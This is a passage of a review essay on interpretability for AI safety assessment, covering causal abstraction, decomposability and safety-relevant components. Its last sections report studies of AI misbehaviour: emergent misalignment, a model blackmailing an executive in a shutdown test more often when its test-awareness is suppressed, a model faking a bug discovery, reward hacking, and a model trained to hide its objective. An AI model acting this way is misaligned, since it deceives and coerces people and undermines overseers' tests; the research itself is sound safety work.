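Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and whose answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. For some of the questions where replacing the whole group changed the preferred answer,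 two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 out of 10 such questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 out of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 out of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Two separate subsets that are each sufficient need not be two mechanisms. In these experiments, the neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects. If each of 12 neurons pushed the answer by 1 and a total push of 4 were enough to change it, the group would contain three separate sets of four that each worked, even though all 12 neurons contributed in the same way. A less confident model would need a smaller push and so would have more such sets. Yavuz found separate sufficient sets in 13 of 15 cases when the model was unsure and in 4 of 13 when it was more confident, but chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results. The experiment is therefore stronger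 evidence against singling out an exact list of neurons than against there being one mechanism.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in individual neurons or groups of neurons. When a variable is spread across a whole layer, researchers first transform the layer's activations with an invertible function, often a rotation, called an alignment map. They then swap some of the transformed coordinates between base and source and reverse the transformation. In distributed alignment search, they learn the map by gradient descent, training it to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

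Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, when the interventions use only values that actual inputs can produce, provided that:

1. the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can;
2. different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
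3. in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
4. the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order; and
5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. No two inputs share an activation vector, so the map can determine the input from the vector, calculate the algorithm's inner variables and store them in the coordinates that researchers will swap. After the swap, the reverse map can produce an activation vector that leads to the required output, because one always exists. The match between the network and the algorithm therefore reveals almost nothing about how the network computes.

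Sutter and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, since some architectures cannot produce every output, but this seems rare in practice.

Their experiments suggest that researchers could run into the problem without looking for it. They took the task of choosing between Mary and John and proposed an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible, multi-layer alignment map, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth assumption. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close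 to perfect accuracy only once training had finished.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the concepts in an explanation often come from the person explaining and get mistaken for the model's own. An explanation that perfectly matches a random network is an extreme case.

### Criteria for choosing

The most obvious fix is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. This assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support. It reports no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found clearly non-linear ones in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite other work as strong evidence that some concepts have non-linear representations,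 which a linear map could miss.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps also produce false positives by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another repair is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps did well on unseen sentences when the names had appeared in the maps' training data, but their accuracy was low when the names were new. This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network stores information.

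Researchers could also prefer the shortest description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding something means having a compressed account of it from which one could reproduce or predict the data. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file doesn't usually help anyone understand the original. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), lists simplicity among the virtues that current interpretability methods often neglect. Researchers who apply this criterion to causal abstraction should count the length of the alignment map as well as the algorithm, because an explanation with a short algorithm is still long if it needs an eight-layer neural network to connect that algorithm to the model.

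Length does not always single out one algorithm, however. Written out, "either but not both" is shorter than "one without the other" because it uses one NOT instead of two. But a neural network can negate a signal with a negative weight, without a separate gate, and if the NOTs aren't counted, both algorithms have three gates. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one additional node is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation, and report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other. Any criterion that respects the symmetry has to rank them equally.

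A pluralist can reply that no single decomposition has to be the correct one. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. Having two decompositions of a network would be just as harmless if both led to the same conclusions about everything a reviewer wanted to predict or change.

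### What non-uniqueness costs a safety review

Safety reviewers often ask whether a network has a particular part, and two good explanations of the same network can differ on this. Suppose the two inputs to the XOR network indicate whether a user has asked about each of two chemicals that are dangerous only in combination. If one explanation says the network computes "either but not both", it includes a part that recognises the dangerous combination, whereas an explanation based on "one without the other" includes no such part. A reviewer who flags any network with such a part would flag or clear this one depending on which explanation she received.

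Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured a related kind of disagreement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same tool would file compatible statements. The test case was again the choice of indirect object in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published work. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how many components were involved.

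Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. If six out of ten analysts filed one statement and four filed another, two chosen at random would disagree 53 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) placed it in the late layers. When Mahale ignored the number of components and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers.

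These disagreements might not matter if the circuits implemented the same computation in different ways, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests can happen. But Mahale found that the circuits' functions agreed barely more than expected by chance. The study is a preprint that covers only one small model and one task. Its circuits were also more consistent than random circuits of the same size, so they contained some information about the model.

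Mahale's statements concern where a behaviour is located, but disagreement could arise in the same way about whether a hazardous component exists. If one decomposition reveals a component that recognises the two chemicals together, and changing it alters the model's answers as predicted on new prompts, the reviewer has found something dangerous even if another decomposition divides the network differently. A decomposition may reveal no such component because it spreads the recognition over several parts that look harmless individually. Before reporting that the model has no such component, the reviewer would need to look for it with other methods and test the model on prompts that mention both chemicals.

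## Whether the parts can be assessed apart from the whole

A reviewer who finds a component that recognises two dangerous chemicals together can test it by itself, but how much she can conclude about the model depends on how strongly the component interacts with the rest of it. If the interactions are weak, assessing parts separately can save a lot of work. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and human problem-solving, gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who can only try whole combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Testers who see only a model's outputs don't get this kind of separate feedback on each part.

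### Nearly decomposable systems

In a 1962 paper, Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact weakly with one another compared with the interactions inside each part. He had worked out the idea a year earlier with the economist Albert Ando, and their joint article also supplied his example. It is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The coupling k between two cubicles is the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of difference:

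| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

If xᵢ is the temperature of cubicle i, then

rate of change of xᵢ = sum over j of kᵢⱼ × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

If ε is the coupling between rooms, subtracting the equation for A2 from the one for A1 shows that their difference shrinks at a rate of 2 + 2ε. Averaging the equations over each room and then subtracting shows that the gap between the rooms' averages shrinks at a rate of 4ε. With ε = 0.01, these rates are 2.02 and 0.04, so a difference within a room halves every 0.34 units of time, while the gap between the rooms' averages halves about every 17 units.

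Suppose room A starts with cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and room B with cubicles at 12 and 8. After 2 units of time, the cubicles in room A differ by less than half a degree, and their average is 19.6. A prediction that ignored room B would have been 20, which is nearly right. In the long run the building settles at 15 degrees, and the same prediction is wrong by 5. But even then, predicting room A's average requires only the average of room B, not the temperature of each cubicle in it. Simon attributed these two properties to nearly decomposable systems: the parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

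The approximation gets worse as the coupling between rooms grows:

| Coupling between rooms | Rate between rooms ÷ rate within a room | Error in room A's average after 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.4 degrees |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.8 degrees |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 4.9 degrees |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 degrees |

At a coupling of 0.5, heat moves between the rooms almost as fast as within them, so room B has already changed room A's average temperature by the time room A settles. At a coupling of 1, the walls between the rooms make no difference, so there is no reason to group the cubicles by room.

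A transformer doesn't settle towards an equilibrium, so Simon's result doesn't apply to it directly. The closest equivalent of elapsed time is the number of later layers an effect passes through. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to a model and its transcoder replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over further layers. Descriptions of a network's parts may likewise be more reliable about immediate effects than the final answer.

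### Parts that change one another

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, distinguish component systems from integrated ones. In a component system, which Simon called nearly decomposable, each part works mainly according to its own internal principles. The organisation strongly affects what the whole does, but only slightly affects how each part works. In an integrated system, the organisation also helps determine what the parts do, often through feedback. Early twentieth-century biochemists treated metabolism as a sequence of separate reactions until they discovered coenzymes, which adjust the breakdown of food to the work the cell is doing.

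A related test, which Bechtel and Richardson take from Grobstein, is whether the members of a system can still function after they separate. Baboons often forage in groups but can also forage alone, so an observer could learn a good deal about a baboon's foraging by watching it alone. Some flowering plants, however, depend entirely on particular birds or insects for pollination, and some of those animals feed on only one kind of plant. An observer could not find out how such a plant reproduces by studying it without its pollinators.

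Simon expected most systems in nature to be nearly decomposable because such systems can evolve faster. He imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted while assembling watches of 1,000 parts each. One builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and loses only the current subassembly when interrupted, while the other loses the whole unfinished watch. Bechtel and Richardson accept that decomposable systems may be more likely to arise, but, citing Richard Levins and William Wimsatt, they add that such systems need not stay decomposable. Once the parts are together, they can specialise and adapt to one another until none works alone. Mitochondria, for instance, were once independent organisms, but nobody can now explain how they function without describing the cell around them.

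Simon's argument gives even less reason to expect separable parts in neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together from the start, so a useful part never has to survive on its own before joining the others. Bechtel and Richardson would still try decomposition, because they regard it as a working assumption that investigators can assess only by trying it. They mention Wimsatt's suggestion of a parameter that compares the interactions within subsystems with those between them. This parameter would estimate how wrong predictions based on separate parts are likely to be.

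### Functions that vary with context

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how much parts can interact before decomposition fails. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, uses "atomism" for the view that one can specify each part's function with little reference to the surrounding system, then use these functions to explain the whole. He thinks the visual area MT is a counterexample. Neuroscientists have generally described MT as representing motion, but about 94 per cent of its cells also respond selectively to depth, and their responses predict how far away an animal judges an object to be. MT can also represent depth when nothing is moving. Since the same cells represent both motion and depth, researchers can't defend atomism by dividing the area into a part for each.

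In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero reject decomposition for some of what the brain does. They hold that the pattern of connections and the dynamics of the whole network explain it instead. A follow-up paper with the same title argues that localization and decomposition fail because complex biological systems depend on context and global constraints, not because of the network methods used to study them.

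Burnston describes a similar argument from Rathkopf, who points to networks in which most nodes are only a few steps apart and a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other. This pattern can help explain how fast a disease spreads through a population without describing how individual people differ.

Burnston accepts that facts of this kind refute atomism, but denies that they refute decomposition. He defends a weaker position, contextualism, which requires only that:

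1. within a given context, investigators can say what each part is doing; and
2. different parts have different profiles, meaning that their functions vary with context in different ways.

He also describes how a brain might switch a part from one function to another. For example, a group of cells might fire at the same rate for light and dark stimuli, but at the peak of a slow background oscillation for dark stimuli and at the trough for light ones. Other areas could then distinguish the two by timing. The oscillation comes from the surrounding system as well as the cells, so nobody could identify the signal from the cells' firing rate alone. A neuroscientist who took the oscillation into account could still say what the cells contribute on each occasion.

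Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, proposes a position between contextualism and the view that functions never change. He distinguishes a part's competence, or capacity to perform a function, from its performance on a particular occasion. The visual area MT is competent to signal both motion and depth, even when the animal is looking at a still scene and MT signals only depth. Burnston had objected that listing a part's dispositions doesn't explain much, because what the part contributes depends on what it actually does in the situation. Barack answers that competence lets neuroscientists generalise from one situation to another. He allows that some changes in the network around a part can alter its competence as well as its performance.

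Barack's distinction is easy to apply to a transformer because the weights stay fixed while the model is in use. An attention head computes the same function from its incoming vectors to its output on every prompt, but the vectors it receives and the way later components use its output vary. For example, silencing context-matching heads makes induction heads attend less accurately, even though the induction heads' weights haven't changed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it may change what a head can do.

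An inspector can't learn much from the fixed function alone, because it is just a large set of numbers. She needs a short description, such as "this head copies names", which is usually based on the head's performance on the prompts that researchers tried. Contextualism allows such descriptions, but Burnston says they stay open to revision as researchers explore new contexts. That is reasonable in a developing science, but in a safety review it means the description covers only the contexts already examined, and an attacker will look for others.

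### Holism about meaning

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, discusses a different kind of holism, about the meanings of words rather than the functions of components. Language models represent words as vectors, which tend to be close together for words with similar meanings. In earlier work, Grindrod and colleagues argued that a word's meaning in such a system consists in its relations to other words. On this view, the more nearest neighbours a word shares across two models, the more similarly they represent its meaning.

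Grindrod concludes that the holistic view still holds if models use sparse features, as long as the features are countable. Sparse features seem to threaten this view because, if a model builds its vector for "king" out of features such as masculine, royal and leader, the word may get its meaning from those features and not from its neighbours. An older finding also suggested this. In an early word model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave approximately the vector for "queen".

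Resolving this debate would not settle whether someone can assess a component separately, because a feature could have a predictable effect on later layers even if its meaning depended on its relations to thousands of others. But on Grindrod's view, two models could represent the same meanings with entirely different directions, since applying the same rotation to every vector in a model's space changes the direction of every word while preserving the distances between them. An inspector who has found the direction for dangerous requests in one model therefore has to find it again in the next.

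Grindrod also mentions a problem with testing features by steering, in which researchers push the activations along a feature's direction and observe the output. They often have to push the feature beyond its usual range to get a noticeable result, and this can break the model. Such a test is unlikely to meet Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which excludes effects that never arise in normal operation.

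### What safety engineers ask of a component

Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have long judged whole systems by their parts. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why these engineers can't rely on testing alone. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Establishing that by testing would take about a billion hours, or roughly 115,000 years.

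Engineers examine the design to gain confidence that testing alone can't provide. If they are 95 per cent confident that the design contains no faults, n hours of successful testing can justify expecting another 10n hours without failure. To gain that confidence, they need a nearly complete understanding of the critical components and how they interact. To make such an understanding possible, they keep the safety-critical parts small and simple, protect them from everything else (partitioning), and define regions that stop a fault from spreading.

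Even with these precautions, interactions between components still need to be studied. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures from system failures, in which every component meets its requirements but a combination that nobody anticipated causes harm. They think many of the worst recent accidents were wholly or partly system failures, including the crashes caused by the Boeing 737's automatic MCAS system. Engineers must also show that anything in the system not derived from its requirements has no unacceptable effect. In a trained network, this applies to practically everything, because nobody wrote the weights to satisfy a specification.

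In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences up through the system. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) write in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* that learned components are hard to assure because people often use machine learning for tasks they can't specify, and usually can't interpret the resulting logic. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the whole trained model as one component and classify its outputs by whether they are expected and whether they are accurate.

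Their classification includes outputs that are both accurate and dangerous. In one example, a car correctly measures its distance from a lane marking, but the marking is an old one that roadworkers had removed. The car may then drift into the neighbouring lane. In another, a drone's collision-avoidance system has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a crash. This is often true, but when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. An engineer would not find either danger by checking the component's accuracy against its own training objective.

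Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand machine learning systems as well as assurance requires. They recommend surrounding learned components with simpler guards that monitor their behaviour and intervene when necessary. Engineers then separately assess the guard, which they designed for the purpose, rather than something inside the network. This works well where a conventional program can recognise unacceptable outputs. But a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to detect other vehicles, and its builders then face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Interpretability researchers are in effect trying to make the inside of the network more like the systems that engineers already know how to assess.

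### How strongly a network's parts interact

Bushnaq and colleagues note that their method assumes a kind of modularity, in which a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. A mechanism can go unused in at least two ways. A piece of a weight matrix contributes nothing when the directions it reads are at right angles to the current activations, and a neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on. The model they decomposed is modular in this sense, since only about 2 per cent of its subcomponents, or 205 on average, mattered at each token.

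Simon's kind of modularity also requires that the parts in use interact only weakly. The 205 subcomponents form 20,910 pairs, and selective use does not show that any of those pairs are independent. For two parts i and j, a simple measure is

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing i − effect of removing j

Suppose two attention heads affect a model's score for "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John. Their interaction is the drop in that score when both are removed, minus the sum of the drops when each is removed alone. If removing either head alone lowers the score by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, the interaction is 0, and someone who measured each head alone could predict the joint result. If either head is enough to produce "Mary", removing one has no effect but removing both might lower the score by 4, so the interaction is 4. If the model needs both heads,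 removing one or both lowers the score by 4, so the interaction is −4.

Experiments have found both parts whose effects nearly add up and parts that interact strongly. The groups of 12 neurons that Yavuz studied had a joint effect close to the sum of their individual effects. The name movers in GPT-2 small interact strongly with their backups, since removing all the name movers lowered the score by only 5 per cent, and similar self-repair occurs in other models. Even in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, most connections of the parts that close quotation marks served other purposes, although counting connections is a crude measure because it ignores how strong each one is and how often it matters.

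Pairwise measurements can still miss effects that depend on three or more parts. Bechtel and Richardson use an example from Lewontin's work on population genetics to show how much harder analysis becomes when such effects are allowed for. A geneticist can describe a population with ten numbers if ten genes with two variants each are inherited independently, but may need 1,023 if the genes are linked. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 205 subcomponents have about 5 × 10⁶¹ subsets. VPD searches for harmful combinations without trying them all, but its subcomponents failed when the search ran long enough, so some of the interactions it treats as unimportant can matter when they occur together.

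### How small errors add up in a proof

The strictest way to get from claims about the parts to a claim about the whole would be a proof. Running a model on every input would, in principle, prove that it meets a standard, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. A compact proof avoids most of this work by using an account of the mechanism. The prover describes what each part contributes, calculates the largest possible error in each description, and shows that the correct answer still gets the highest score even if all the errors count against it.

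The errors need not be large to defeat such a proof. Suppose the described parts give the correct token a lead of 4 logits over every rival. The account leaves out 400 tiny contributions, each of which could change the lead by up to 0.02 in either direction:

worst total = 400 × 0.02 = 8

typical total, if each is 0.02 with a random sign = √400 × 0.02 = 0.4

In practice the model would almost always be right, because the small contributions would mostly cancel. The proof fails because the prover can't rule out a prompt on which they all add up in the same direction. To do that, she would have to find structure in the small contributions that prevents it, and so explain part of what she had hoped to ignore.

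Errors also grow as they pass through layers. If each layer's description adds an error of at most e, and each layer can magnify an error it receives by a factor of up to g, then after n layers

largest possible error = e × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

With e = 0.01 and g = 1.5, the bound is about 0.08 after 4 layers and about 66 after 20. The true error may be far smaller, since few inputs would cause the greatest magnification at every layer. But a proof based only on the bound for each layer has to allow for such inputs.

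Current decompositions would be a poor starting point for assessing parts separately, because transcoders leave large reconstruction errors and don't explain attention patterns. Researchers can still use transcoder features to form hypotheses and check them on prompts, because ordinary tests only require that errors are usually small. Worst-case errors matter more when someone is searching for a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards.

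### Applying the four conditions

To assess a part separately, researchers must be able to pick it out and find it again. They can do this, at least within one model with fixed weights, because they can specify a head, a direction or a subcomponent exactly.

For some parts, we can state what the part contributes at its boundary. Cammarata and colleagues described curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by hand, and many induction and previous-token heads have good short descriptions. But for most parts of a language model, the only complete description is the matrix itself, which an inspector can't use. A part that reads signals from many others may also need a description of how it responds to all of them, just as a description of visual area MT has to cover both motion and depth.

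Researchers have not yet shown that any description of a part's function holds over every input that a broad safety claim covers. Their descriptions have held on new examples from the tasks they studied, and occasionally on harder examples. Gao and colleagues, for instance, correctly predicted a model's errors on very long lists.

The remaining requirement, that the claim about the whole should follow from the parts and their organisation, is the hardest to meet. In toy networks with known structure, researchers can reconstruct the whole from its parts, and in language models the separate effects of some groups of neurons nearly add up to their combined effect. But backup components, shared connections and accumulated small errors prevent anyone from deriving a language model's general behaviour from separate tests of its components. Language models therefore seem to lie between component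 systems and integrated ones, and where they lie probably depends on the behaviour.

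## Components with safety-relevant functions found or built so far

Even if safety reviewers cannot predict a model's general behaviour from its parts, they may want to know whether one component contributes to one kind of harm. Researchers have found such components by comparing models before and after harmful training, and by working out which words a model's activations make it more likely to output. They have also trained small models to keep unwanted knowledge in a part they can delete. Most of this work supports what Craver calls contextual descriptions, because it connects a component to something the whole model does. There are few isolated or constitutive descriptions.

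### Persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training it on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

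To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer. They then narrowed the features down:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model along the direction of each of the top 1,000 features.
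3. They kept the ten features that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The most powerful of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards. Steering GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm.

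Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many personas in pre-training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad persona because this makes the advice more likely, which lowers the loss. It also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely. If this is right, training strengthened the feature because of its effect on advice about cars, and the suggestion to rob a bank is a by-product.

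The evidence meets three of the four conditions that Craver and colleagues set for being a component. The feature is more active in the misaligned models, turning it up produces misbehaviour, and turning it down reduces misbehaviour. The fourth condition, matching, is less certain, as in other steering tests, because the team chose the steering strength based on how coherent the answers remained.

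The feature's role is also narrower than "misalignment". Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No single feature produced quite the same pattern of misbehavior as any of the fine-tuned models.

Still, the toxic persona feature revealed a problem that ordinary testing missed. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially with 5 per cent bad data, when the model still scored zero for misbehaviour. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored zero on the main misbehaviour test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

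The OpenAI team acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a few prompts were enough to elicit it, and the fine-tuning was brief. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they did not test whether someone who had never seen the misbehaviour could tell which of those 100 features caused harm. The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misbehaviour score to 0.1 per cent.

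In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to role-play that defeats safeguards, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers in a well-behaved model to as much as 62 per cent. Steering could also return misaligned models to near their normal rate. They then searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pre-training.

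The contextual description of the toxic persona feature is therefore fairly well supported, at least for models fine-tuned in this way. The isolated description is only a list of texts that activate the feature, which is not enough to reliably predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar kind of text. There is no constitutive description of the process that activates the feature. No one has traced how later layers turn its activation into advice to rob a bank either, and Wang and colleagues suggest that doing so may require studying circuits.

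### Representations a model can put into words

Persona features come from a large learned dictionary, and researchers have to work out what each entry means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, starts from words instead. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers look for the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

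They do this with a Jacobian, a matrix that states how much each number in one vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. For layer l, they compute

J(l) = average of [change in the final vector at position t′ per unit change in the layer-l vector at position t]

The average covers all positions t′ from t onwards in 1,000 texts. Averaging matters because a direction might lead to the word "rugby" in one text for reasons specific to that text. Multiplying J(l) by the matrix that converts final vectors into token scores gives one direction for every token. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space is the set of activation vectors that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these token directions, usually no more than 25.

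One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation, so that 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would become 1 and 5, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

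To test whether a swap along some other direction for "spider" would have worked equally well, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the answer changed on only 6 per cent of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space at later layers.

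Routine processing seems to bypass the J-space. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 was working with a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token hardly affected performance on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, but the most extensive version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. These results support a contextual description in which the J-space makes intermediate results available to whichever later computation needs them.

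The weights partly explain how it does this. MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copied them from one position to another. When the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model what it detected, it named the concept 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent after they disabled those heads. The researchers have not established how a representation gets into the J-space, which a fuller constitutive description would also explain. The Jacobian is a kind of isolated description, but it gives only the average effect of small changes and could be wrong about a particular prompt.

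### Evaluation awareness and hidden aims

The Anthropic researchers also applied the J-lens to safety tests. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

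The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The model then said that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7 per cent. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one of the things keeping it from blackmail.

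The researchers may have removed more than the recognition of a test. "Fake" was among the 28 words, and it appears in their other cases with different meanings. It appeared while Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and inserted one that it could present as a discovery, "fake" appeared as it decided to do so. Removing the "fake" direction might therefore also weaken a model's representation of its own dishonesty. A monitor that watches for "fake" would need the surrounding text to distinguish a model that is deceiving someone from one that has noticed a deception.

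Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, its published report on the model, describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and testing for deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour by agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) quotes the card's finding that the inhibition led to "modest increases" in some forms of misbehaviour. The blackmail experiment is consistent with this finding. If a model behaves better when it represents its situation as a test, its test results will make it look somewhat safer than it is in use.

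Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4b* of a third-party summary, Anthropic monitored transcripts from the model's training using sparse autoencoder features for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a task), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The *White-Box Interpretability* part of the summary describes features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to select causally important ones. A developer has thus used internal features for monitoring during training. However, a label mainly describes what activates a feature, and gradients only estimate the feature's effect.

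Detecting a hidden aim is harder, because auditors may not know which words to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model for practising such audits. They trained it to believe that reward models, the automated raters used in fine-tuning, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers then tested whether teams could discover the objective. Some teams could examine the model's internals, while others had access only to its outputs.

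*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports J-lens readings from the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 words, even for questions as neutral as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens, a simpler method that applies the final conversion into token scores directly to earlier layers, found neither word in the misaligned model.

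These readings fall short of a successful audit because the researchers counted two words they already knew to be relevant. An auditor would have to pick those words out from others such as "assistant" and "chat". The readings are also only observational, so they don't show that the representations of "reward" and "bias" cause the model to add chocolate to banana bread. Even the contextual description is therefore incomplete.

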